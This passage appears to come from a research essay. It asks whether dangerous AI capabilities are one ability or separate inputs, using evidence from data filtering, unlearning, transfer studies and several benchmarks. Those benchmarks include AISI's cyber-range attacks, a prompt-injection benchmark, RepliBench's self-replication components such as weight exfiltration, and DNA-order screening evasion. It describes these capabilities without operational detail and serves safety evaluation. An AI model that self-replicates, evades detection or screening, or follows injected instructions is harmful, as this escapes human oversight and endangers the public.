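A researcher can train two language models on the same data except for the chemistry, or copy a finished model and alter only the copy. The researcher can then give both versions the same tests as often as needed, because earlier tests don't affect later results. Psychologists can't raise the same child twice, once with chemistry lessons and once without, so they mostly have to rely on accidents, such as brain damage that impairs one ability and spares another.

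The leaderboard studies could not show whether their general factor is an ability inside each model. Changing one component of a model gives better evidence, as long as the researcher also measures success on a whole task.

### What each model predicts

Let z be an AI model's success rate on a whole task, such as a simulated intrusion, and suppose that it depends only on the construct and on unrelated error, e. In the reflective model,

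z = bξ + e

where b is how much success rises when the ability ξ rises by one unit. Now a researcher changes something specific to the first test, so that its error term, ε₁, changes by d. The test score changes by d too. But ξ stays where it was, so the change in success is

Δz = b × Δξ = 0

In the formative model, z = bη + e, and the first component, y₁, helps to make up η. If y₁ changes by d and the other components stay the same, η changes by γ₁d, so

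Δz = bγ₁d

The evaluator's AI model scored 80 on hazardous knowledge, 55 on planning and 45 on tool use. Suppose retraining lowers only the knowledge score, to 40. If each component has a weight of one third and each point of the construct corresponds to 0.6 percentage points of success, the formative model predicts that success will fall by 0.6 × 40 / 3 = 8 percentage points. The reflective model predicts no fall. Both models are compatible with the new scores of 40, 55 and 45, so the component scores can't show which is correct.

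The new scores contradict the structural version of the reflective model, which the test by VanderWeele and Vansteelandt is designed to reject. They don't contradict the weaker version, because it allows an outside influence, such as retraining, to affect only one test.

| Knowledge score | Planning and tool-use scores | Whole-task success | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | No change | No change | One ability, or a component with no weight |
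| Falls | No change | Falls | Separate inputs |
| Falls | Fall in proportion to their loadings | Falls | One ability, which the change has lowered |

The second row is evidence against the view that all influence on success passes through a single ability. It doesn't prove that a formative model is right, because several related latent variables could also produce this result, as VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out. Still, the test can produce evidence against either reading, which makes it better than the studies of language models' personalities that Sühr and colleagues criticise for having little chance of a negative result.

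### Filtering hazardous text from the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch to test whether leaving out certain biology texts would keep a model from learning their content. All had the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. A looser version used a second program to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase and restore some of them.

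The researchers then asked the model biology questions from WMDP, a 2024 benchmark of weapons-related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself. In one format, the model chose among four visible options. In the other, it didn't see the options together, and the researchers took the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing would score 25 percent in both formats.

| Training data | WMDP biology, options visible | WMDP biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
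|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Looser filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the strict filter reduced the model's score on the biology test to the level of guessing but lowered its scores on the general tests by only half a point. This is very hard to explain as a fall in one general ability. The result shows that hazardous knowledge can vary separately from general performance, but a reflective model that includes a factor specific to the biology test also allows for that. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure an end-to-end outcome. They say that WMDP doesn't directly test biological risk, which may require other capabilities, such as using software tools.

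They also removed 405 questions from the visible-options test because three other language models could answer them from the options alone. On these questions, the strict filter lowered accuracy from 73 to 49 percent, a much larger drop than on the remaining questions. Guessing from the options probably depends on some familiarity with biology, so a "knowledge" score on the full benchmark would have mixed knowing the answer with recognising what a correct answer looks like.

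Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models had up to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation.

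This experiment came somewhat closer to testing a whole task, because the models also wrote free answers to common health questions. Another language model rated the filtered model's answers about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's, and about a quarter as relevant and coherent. Answers to non-medical requests were hardly worse. But answering one question is much simpler than completing a task with many steps. The loss of coherence also makes it harder to treat the inputs as separate, because an evaluator might well score coherence as its own component, but here it depended on whether the model knew the subject.

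Two separately trained models may also differ by chance. In the *Deep Ignorance* results, the score on a general test of predicting the last word of a passage rose from 47 to 54 percent under the looser filter, although the filter targeted biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that could avoid this problem by confining chosen knowledge to one part of a model during training. A developer could then get two versions from a single training run, one before deleting that part and one after. The paper tests the method on Spanish and on Wikipedia's biology articles, but measures only how well the models predict text, which it warns may not reflect performance on tasks. The method therefore offers a cleaner comparison for the intervention test, but the paper does not run that test.

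All three studies changed models' knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering training data seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as writing toxic text doesn't depend on any particular facts. If so, filtering could help to estimate how much a dangerous capability depends on knowledge, but it would be a poor way to estimate how much it depends on planning or persistence, because there is no obvious set of documents to leave out.

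### What unlearning changed

Earlier work mostly tried to remove knowledge from finished models. The WMDP benchmark, released in 2024, came with experiments on *unlearning*, in which a developer trains a model to suppress particular knowledge while keeping the rest. A low WMDP score after unlearning seemed to show that only one component had changed.

Later work found that the knowledge was often still there. Rathi and Radford cite a series of studies in which researchers easily recovered it, and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it. O'Brien and colleagues add that unlearning methods can have major side effects and are difficult to evaluate.

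In the intervention test, a researcher can therefore change an indicator without changing the component behind it. Suppose an unlearned model does badly on WMDP but still completes a whole task that requires the same knowledge. This looks like the first row of the table above, which favours one ability, but the formative model also predicts no change in success if the unlearned model still has the knowledge and only fails to show it on WMDP. The 2024 results therefore support neither reading, and they included no measure of success on a whole task.

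### Training in one domain and testing the others

A researcher can also improve one component and see whether the others change. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each problem many times and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

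Both models got better at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. A rise in one general ability should have raised those scores in both models, and a gain specific to mathematics should have left them unchanged. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not raise all of its other scores.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. A model's chance of solving a problem is the sum, over all strategies that work for it, of

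P(choosing the strategy) × P(executing it correctly)

Suppose a model uses each of two strategies half the time and executes each correctly 80 percent of the time. One task requires the first strategy and another requires the second, so the model succeeds on each task 40 percent of the time. If mathematics training raises its use of the first strategy to 90 percent without changing how well it executes either one, it will succeed on the first task 72 percent of the time and on the second only 8 percent.

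The evidence for this is reasonable, though it comes from one model, Qwen. Across 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct approaches per question before training and 2.66 after. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, so training may have made some rare approaches more common while making others less common.

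Whether training appears to improve a model on a test can depend on how many attempts the model gets. In mathematics, training most often raised the share of problems that a model solved in one attempt and lowered the share that it solved at least once in 1,024. On a puzzle called BoxNet, Qwen improved on both measures, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Gemma got worse with one attempt and better with 1,024. Even "BoxNet ability" is therefore ambiguous unless the number of attempts is specified. This ambiguity would matter for a dangerous capability if an attacker could easily try again after failing.

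Other transfer experiments suggest that evaluators may be dividing capabilities into the wrong categories. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares training on problems that share the test problems' topic with training on problems that share their method of reasoning. Sharing the method helped more in all 40 comparisons, across five base models. The average advantage was 10.8 percentage points in one set of experiments and 14.3 in the other, even though the same-topic problems were worded more like the test problems. If this holds beyond mathematics, tests labeled "biology" and "software" could share an input that neither label describes.

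*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains in mathematics to other domains much better than models that learned by imitating worked solutions. But Cheng and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning models also got worse on some tasks, and that the Qwen model trained by imitation beat the others on a set of graduate-level science questions.

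Together, the transfer results favour the view that composite scores measure several inputs rather than one ability. They do not establish a formative model of any capability, because the outcomes were benchmark scores and nobody measured how changing one input affected success on a larger task.

### A sweep of preference training

Some experiments vary the strength of a training method instead of its subject. In *The Viscosity of Logic* (January 2026), Pollanen studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is preferred. He trained a fresh copy of Mistral-7B, a small, freely downloadable model, at each of 13 strengths, then tested each trained copy on 14 short probes of logic, arithmetic, formatting and other skills. The score on a probe is positive when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

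Two of the three logic probes were syllogisms, and their scores correlated at −0.71 across the 13 settings, so settings that improved one generally worsened the other. If the training had affected both probes only through a single logical ability, the two scores should have risen and fallen together.

At a setting of 0.01, the model scored −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62 on the three logic probes, and Pollanen reports an average of +0.04. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the model barely passed on logic, although it failed two of the three probes.

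This suggests that the "logic" score combines separate things, but the experiment is too small to support much more. The main sweep used one training run per setting. Even if the 13 runs count as independent observations, the 95 percent interval around −0.71 extends from about −0.91 to −0.26. Repeated runs also varied a great deal. At a setting of 0.01, the average for resisting false claims was +1.25 in the main sweep but −0.75 across five runs elsewhere in the paper.

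The probes also don't measure task success. Pollanen tracked accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems and emphasises that it peaked at a setting of 0.02 while the logic scores were "strongly negative". But his table gives the logic average at that setting as −0.02, which is almost zero. The two syllogism scores moved in opposite directions, which is more convincing and counts against a single logical ability in this one model. That result could still fit a reflective model if it came from factors specific to each syllogism. The experiment has no end-to-end outcome, so it can't show whether either probe mattered for any larger task.

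### Supplying a missing input

Experiments can also give a model something it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of research papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well when they had the abstract, so they could still read and apply facts they had lost.

An evaluator who tested the filtered model alone would therefore learn little about how it performs with a good library. This fits the view that knowledge is a separate input that can come from outside the model. The test was easy, though, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. A whole task would require the model to work out what information it lacked, find it, and use it at the right moment.

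Research on tools has the opposite gap, with real end-to-end outcomes but no measure of how much the tools contributed. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review systems in which a language model plans a task, calls other software and acts on the output. They write that this added software can make a system more capable than the language model alone. One of their examples is CRISPR-GPT, which helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Those researchers used the complete system, so measuring the tools' contribution would require similar researchers to attempt the same experiments with the same language model and no tools.

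Chan and colleagues also conclude that hands-on laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. If so, a planning tool could help a trained biologist finish an experiment but do nothing for someone who can't handle the samples. In the formative equation, a component's weight doesn't depend on the levels of the other components, so an estimate from one group of users might be badly wrong for another.

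### When an edit touches more than one component

Real edits rarely change one component and nothing else, although the derivation assumed that a researcher can do this. O'Brien and colleagues checked their list of terms on a sample of labelled documents, and only 44 percent of the documents it flagged contained the knowledge they wanted to remove. The rest were harmless. Harmless documents were probably an even larger share of those removed from the real training data, because more than a third of the sample was target material, far more than in ordinary web text.

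*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering one domain can substantially affect capabilities in another. Some capabilities may be impossible to separate even in principle. For example, finding a flaw in a program to repair it requires much of the knowledge needed to exploit the flaw.

A researcher can address this serious objection by using the tests that the edit was not meant to affect. Suppose a filter aimed at knowledge also lowers planning by 0.08 standard deviations and tool use by 0.06, and their loadings on general ability, ξ, are 0.8 and 0.6. Both falls imply that ξ dropped by 0.1. If each unit of ξ corresponds to half a standard deviation of whole-task success, success should fall by 0.05 standard deviations. If it falls by 0.40 instead, the drop in general ability explains only an eighth of the loss.

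That calculation can't rule out damage to something nobody tested, such as persistence. It would help to give the filtered model the missing facts in its prompt. If its success rate then recovers, lost persistence probably didn't cause the drop, because a few pages of biology would not have restored it. O'Brien and colleagues have in effect run this experiment, removing the facts and then supplying them, but with quiz questions instead of a whole task.

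A practical obstacle is that the models are small. The training runs for *Deep Ignorance* came under a computing contract worth $476,000, and the researchers stopped when their unfiltered model reached about 50 percent on the standard WMDP biology test. They did not train the models to hold a conversation or use tools. Models like these would probably fail at almost any long task with or without the missing knowledge, and comparing two success rates near zero would not show how much that knowledge matters. The experiment needs a model that sometimes succeeds, though the task doesn't have to be dangerous. Following Rathi and Radford's choice of medicine, researchers could train a larger model without medical text and an otherwise identical model with it, give both the same records and software, and compare how often each takes a simulated patient from first symptoms to a correct treatment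 plan.

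## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities by component and end to end

The available evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from evaluations of finished models. Some evaluators test components, such as hazardous knowledge or a single hacking skill. Others test a whole task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and a few have done both with the same models. No published experiment seems to have removed one input from a capable model and measured how well the model completes a dangerous task from start to finish.

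If one ability produces all these results, component scores should rise and fall together across models, and models with equal component scores should do about equally well on the whole task. If the components are separate inputs, a model can score well on most of them and still fail the whole task because it lacks one.

### Knowledge, defence and severity in twelve models

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a model's dangerous capability as its ability to help an outsider move towards causing harm when that person can only send it messages. They tested twelve commercial models in chemistry and biology. They measured knowledge with 3,773 four-option questions and a Rasch model that allows for guessing. Only 304 of the questions concern specific hazards, and the rest cover the underlying science.

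The defence score came from 298 scenarios. In each one, an automated attacker pressed the model for five rounds, and a language model marked the conversation out of 100, with higher marks for stronger resistance. The severity score came from 200 open requests. When a model answered one, the same language model marked how usable the hazardous content was.

| Pair of measures | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
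|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and defence | 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.47 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Defence and severity | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.78 |

Jin and colleagues read these figures as evidence of distinct constructs in this domain, but also describe the measures more cautiously as "non-redundant rather than independent". Twelve models are too few to support the stronger description. All three intervals include 0.64, the average correlation among Kearns's puzzle tasks, which had a dominant first factor.

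Noise probably lowers the two correlations that involve severity. The twelve models' severity scores fall within 8.6 points of one another, so small marking errors can change how the models rank. When five other language models marked a sample of the same answers, their marks correlated with the original ones at only 0.42 to 0.58.

A sharper test is available because Jin and colleagues published separate results for biology and chemistry. If knowledge and defence are distinct, a model's knowledge of biology should predict its knowledge of chemistry better than it predicts its defence in biology. Ranking the twelve models on the published scores gives these correlations:

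| Pair of measures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of biology and knowledge of chemistry | 0.70 |
| Defence in biology and defence in chemistry | 0.89 |
| Knowledge and defence, both in biology | 0.27 |
| Knowledge and defence, both in chemistry | 0.66 |

Knowledge and defence look distinct in biology, but in chemistry a model's knowledge predicts its defence almost as well as it predicts its knowledge of biology. With only twelve models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so both patterns are uncertain.

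The direction of the correlation between knowledge and defence is more informative than its size. In this sample, the models that knew most tended to be harder to misuse. If one underlying "dangerousness" produced both scores, they should have been the easiest to misuse, because more knowledge makes a model more dangerous and stronger defence makes it less so. This pattern counts against reading everything that FUSE measures as one attribute.

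But this is weak evidence about whether a model's *abilities* are separate, because defence is a safeguard. How strongly a model resists depends on its developer's choices, and part of the resistance may come from outside the model. Three of the Claude models returned an empty reply in 68 to 79 percent of the conversation turns, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign of a filter between the model and the user. They scored empty replies as valid refusals. Claude Opus 4 had a defence score of 89.9 overall, but 69.4 in the scenarios where none of its replies were empty. A developer could switch off such a filter without changing the model's abilities.

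The filter also affects comparisons of expected harm, which Jin and colleagues calculate as the share of requests a model answers times the average severity of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 82 percent of the requests with an average severity of 78, for an expected harm of 64. GPT-3.5 looks worse at 70 because it answered every request, with an average severity of 70. But nearly all of Opus 4.8's missing answers were empty replies. If it would have answered those requests without the filter, its expected harm would be 77, higher than GPT-3.5's.

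Knowledge and severity are the closest FUSE comes to measuring two separate abilities, and the interval for their correlation includes both zero and 0.85. FUSE also doesn't measure whole-task outcomes, since it leaves out long autonomous tasks and physical work. Jin and colleagues ran a small cybersecurity version with three models, which all scored above 98 percent on knowledge but ranged from 32 to 61 on defence. High knowledge scores therefore don't guarantee high defence scores, but with only three models, all near the top of the knowledge test, the results can't show whether the two are related.

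### Agent-safety benchmarks that disagree

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether one safety benchmark could substitute for another when a developer chooses a model to act as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). They ran the same 18 models on three benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

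The three benchmarks ranked the models very differently. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and parallel analysis kept no factors, whereas it kept one in Zhu's data on general benchmarks. Wang and colleagues rightly decline to draw conclusions about latent factors from so few models. With 18 models, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.27 to 0.62, so the analysis could have missed a moderately strong common factor.

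At an earlier stage of the same project, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which Wang and colleagues initially read as a trade-off between recognising danger and refusing to cause it. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a sample that small can easily mislead. The 18-model estimate also depends on which developers' models are included. Removing one developer's models at a time gives correlations from −0.22 to +0.39.

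Noise doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because two tests of similar behaviour did agree. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by standard tricks. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to both tests measuring harmful compliance.

AgentHarm also mixes willingness with ability, because a model that tries to do harm and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of the 18 models on this measure, but it is a small model that scored close to guessing on a graduate-level science exam. It also had the lowest score of the 18 for recognising harmless records as harmless and was the second most likely to follow hidden instructions. A developer who saw only its AgentHarm score couldn't tell whether it had refused harmful tasks or failed at them.

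A weak model may look safe on one test because it can't complete the task and unsafe on another because it can't spot an attack. In a factor analysis, the two safety scores could therefore be weakly correlated even if a single ability drove performance on both tests. The audit is good evidence that one agent-safety score can't replace another, but it can't show how many abilities produce the scores.

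### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured their ability at both component cybersecurity skills and whole attacks. Its narrow tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). Its *cyber ranges* are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

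One range, called The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 computers. The model must complete 32 steps in sequence to take data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the results, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported the first complete attack. Its follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), added results for a newer version of the same model and for GPT-5.5.

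| Model | Report | Complete attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | not stated |

The two columns of results give different impressions of the April models. Mythos Preview completed about 38 percent more steps than Opus 4.6 on average, but it obtained the data in three of its ten runs, while Opus 4.6 never did. Ten runs per model leave a lot of uncertainty. If two models were equally good, a difference as large as that between 3 and 6 completions would still arise by chance more than a third of the time.

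### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a model succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, and success at one step has no bearing on success at the others. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is

0.95³² = 0.19

At 99 percent per step, the chance is

0.99³² = 0.72

An evaluator who reported the average step would see a gain of 4 percentage points, while the completion rate rose by 53.

High component scores alongside frequent failure on the whole task are compatible with a single general ability, as well as with whole attacks requiring something that the component tests miss. A single general ability could raise the reliability of every step from 95 to 99 percent, and the completion rate for an attack with many steps would still start far below the component scores and then climb steeply.

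The assumption of independence is also wrong for real attacks, partly because steps differ in difficulty. If 31 steps succeed 99 percent of the time and one succeeds 26 percent of the time, the completion rate is again 19 percent. Perfecting the 31 easy steps would raise it only to 26 percent, while improving the hard one to 99 percent would raise it to 72 percent.

If a model can also retry each failed step once, and the attempts are independent, 95 percent reliability per attempt becomes 99.75 percent per step, and the completion rate rises to 92 percent. AISI found that models kept making progress as their token limit increased, up to 100 million tokens per run. Some of the apparent gain in skill could therefore come from having more tokens for retries.

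Some causes also affect many steps of the same run. A model may do well throughout a run because it understood the network early, or badly because it lost track of its plan. Suppose that every step succeeds in half of a model's runs, and each step succeeds 90 percent of the time in the other half. The average success rate per step is still 95 percent, but the model completes 52 percent of its runs.

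If an evaluator knows only that each of 32 steps succeeds in 95 percent of runs, the completion rate for the whole task could be anything from 0 to 95 percent. It is 95 percent if all the failures fall in the same runs. It is zero if every run has at least one failure, which is possible because 32 steps that each fail in 5 percent of runs produce more failures than there are runs.

AISI's published averages offer a rough check on the simple model. If every step had the same chance of success, p, and a run stopped at its first failure, the average number of completed steps would be

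p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

To average 16 steps, Opus 4.6 would then need a p of about 0.953, and it would complete the attack 22 percent of the time. It completed none of its ten runs, which would happen about 9 percent of the time at that rate. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps. With a 30 percent completion rate, the simple model predicts that failed runs would average about 12 steps.

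A few hard steps in the middle or later part of the chain would produce both differences. The evidence is weak because each model had only ten runs, but it fits AISI's description of another model, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

A second range, Cooling Tower, shows that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system in only 7 steps, yet the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, half as often as it completed the 32-step attack. If the steps within each range were equally difficult and independent, these results would imply a reliability of 84 percent per step in Cooling Tower and 98 percent in the 32-step range. The April version never completed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer network before the industrial equipment mattered, so its failure gave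 no evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

### Equal on narrow tasks, unequal on whole attacks

Two models that matched on the components but differed on the whole task would be stronger evidence for separate inputs. AISI reported something close to this in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models that anyone can download with models available only through their developers.

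Two downloadable models did worse relative to their competitors in a long attack than on narrow tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 narrow tasks, but in the 32-step attack it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI didn't count among the leading models in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 in the attack.

One explanation is that long attacks depend on an input that the narrow tasks hardly require, such as keeping to a plan for many hours. But AISI says it can't tell from the paths the models took whether they stalled because a particular step needed more hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain the planning. It also regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are so few of them. Models had 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a narrow task and 100 million for a run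 in the range, so a model that makes poor use of a large budget would show the same pattern.

A component test also cannot show which of two models is better once both score close to 100 percent. A harder whole task may then separate them, even if they differ in only one ability. By May 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on AISI's six longest narrow tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives pass rates of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks in a more advanced set.

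The most recent results have this problem. In September 2026, the security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on sets of short challenges. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests of the same two models and a newer one in a harder range with stronger security and no planted route in.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
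|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks, short challenges | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws, short challenges | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection, short challenges | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy range, complete attacks | none | 11 of 11 |

The component figures are from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the run count is from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models' plain averages across the three components are 77 and 84. From those averages alone, a reader would hardly have expected one model to fail every time and the other to succeed every time. But GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score on two of the three components, so its real lead on them could be much larger than the table shows.

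Evasion is the one component that didn't improve. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run of the range, although it escaped detection in only about half of Irregular's challenges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack. One inference is that evasion might matter a great deal against a network with people watching it. If so, the weight of a component in the formative model depends on the target, and weights estimated from a range without active defenders would give the wrong capability score for an attack on a network that has them.

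Even a test of a whole attack covers at most the parts its designers include. A configuration error in Zero Energy let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, so the result is weak evidence of whether they could have gained that initial access. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured ability much more directly than FUSE's defence score did.

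### Self-replication in parts

RepliBench, a benchmark that AISI researchers published in 2025, tests the components of self-replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without permission. These are obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping them running.

A model that reliably sets up copies of itself but can't obtain a computer to run them on doesn't replicate, so an average over the four parts could be badly misleading. The separate scores can still show which part currently prevents replication, provided the four parts leave out nothing important.

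Evidence from end-to-end tests is scarce in this area, partly because a realistic test would be dangerous to run. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI's December 2025 report found early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and found no spontaneous harmful behaviour.

### Biology on a computer

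*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three biological tasks: designing pieces of DNA for assembly, disguising DNA orders to evade suppliers' safety screening, and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Each task corresponds to a step on a possible path to acquiring a hazardous sequence, but the three don't cover the whole path.

Every model that gave usable answers outscored the median human expert on each task, though the experts had at most five hours per task and averaged only 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. Some models scored perfectly on DNA design or the robot task, for which published methods exist, but all did worst on the screening task, which has no published method. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply established methods better than they invent new ones. The scores are consistent with applying and inventing methods being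 separate inputs, but a single ability could produce the same scores if the screening task is harder.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every version of the screening task. The researchers corrected scores for refusals, because counting refusals as zeros would have measured the models' safeguards, but this correction can't work for a model that never answers. A factor analysis would have to leave out some of the most capable models or guess what they could do.

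The researchers suggest that tests of successive steps could together be used to estimate success on the whole path. This is more promising with three steps than it was with 32. If a model completes each step in 90 percent of attempts, its chance of completing all three is between 70 and 90 percent, however the steps are related. The range widens quickly as steps are added, and untested steps could reduce the chance of success to zero.

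Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. They had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write instructions for a harmless DNA assembly, and all three attempts succeeded, a better record than the models had in simulation. They think the real attempts went better because a human assistant reported each error back to the model until the instructions ran, while models in the simulation often didn't check their own work. The component score underestimated performance on the real task because the test left models to find errors that the assistant reported in the laboratory.

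### Novices in a laboratory

Physical work is harder to test. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks modelled on parts of a virology workflow, with or without help from language models. Completion rates for the workflow were 5.2 percent with the models and 6.6 percent without them. In their review, Chan and colleagues report that the trial found modest gains in intermediate progress but no significant improvement in completing the tasks.

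The completion rates correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a rough 95 percent interval around the difference runs from −9 to +6 percentage points, so the data are consistent with the models having nearly doubled the completion rate. The trial gives good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on complete novices, but much weaker evidence that there was no effect.

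Written tests from about the same time gave a very different impression. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory problems, the leading model answered 43.8 percent correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for human virologists in their own areas of expertise. Someone who took that score to measure one general "biology capability" would probably have expected the model to help a novice a great deal.

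There are at least three possible explanations for the mismatch. Skill at handling samples may be a separate input that good advice can't replace, as Chan and colleagues' emphasis on hands-on skill suggests. Novices may have been unable to ask the right questions or recognise the right answers, in which case the user, not the model, lacked a necessary input. Or the novices without AI may have found most of the same information elsewhere, so the model's knowledge added little. The first two explanations favour a formative reading of what a person and a model can do together, but the trial didn't vary these inputs separately, so its results can't establish which explanation is right.

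None of the explanations does much to settle whether the model itself has a single ability, because the written test measured a model working alone and the trial measured people. A model could have a single, very strong ability in biology and still fail to turn a beginner into a competent technician.

In a study published in 2026, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biological tasks that people could do entirely on a computer. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the size of that effect directly with the laboratory result, because the studies used different designs. Still, the contrast makes it unlikely that a single figure for AI assistance could describe both computer and laboratory work.

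Not everyone accepts that physical skill is such a large barrier. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that trials like this one understate the risk because researchers exaggerate how much unwritten know-how the work requires. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement of AISI's December 2025 report, says that AI systems were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would have been out of their reach. The announcement doesn't describe the experiments behind that statement, so the randomised trial deserves more weight on whether novices could complete a whole workflow.

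The trial's main weakness now is that its models date from mid-2025, and no published laboratory trial seems to have repeated the comparison with models from 2026. A repeat would be more informative about separate inputs if it also varied participants' laboratory experience, for example by giving half of each group a week of hands-on training. If the models helped only the trained participants, a weighted sum of knowledge and manual skill could not describe the result.

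## Calculations and simulations of what a single score loses

The laboratory trial could not show how a model's knowledge and a person's skill combine, because nobody varied them separately. But an evaluator can assume a way of combining inputs and calculate what a headline score would leave out. Suppose an attack has three parts, the first requiring hazardous knowledge, the second planning and the third tool use, and an AI model's score on each is its chance of completing that part. Model A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, while Model B scores 0.6 on all three.

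| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.216 |

The arithmetic mean puts A slightly ahead, while the other three rules put B well ahead.

### What each rule assumes about substitution

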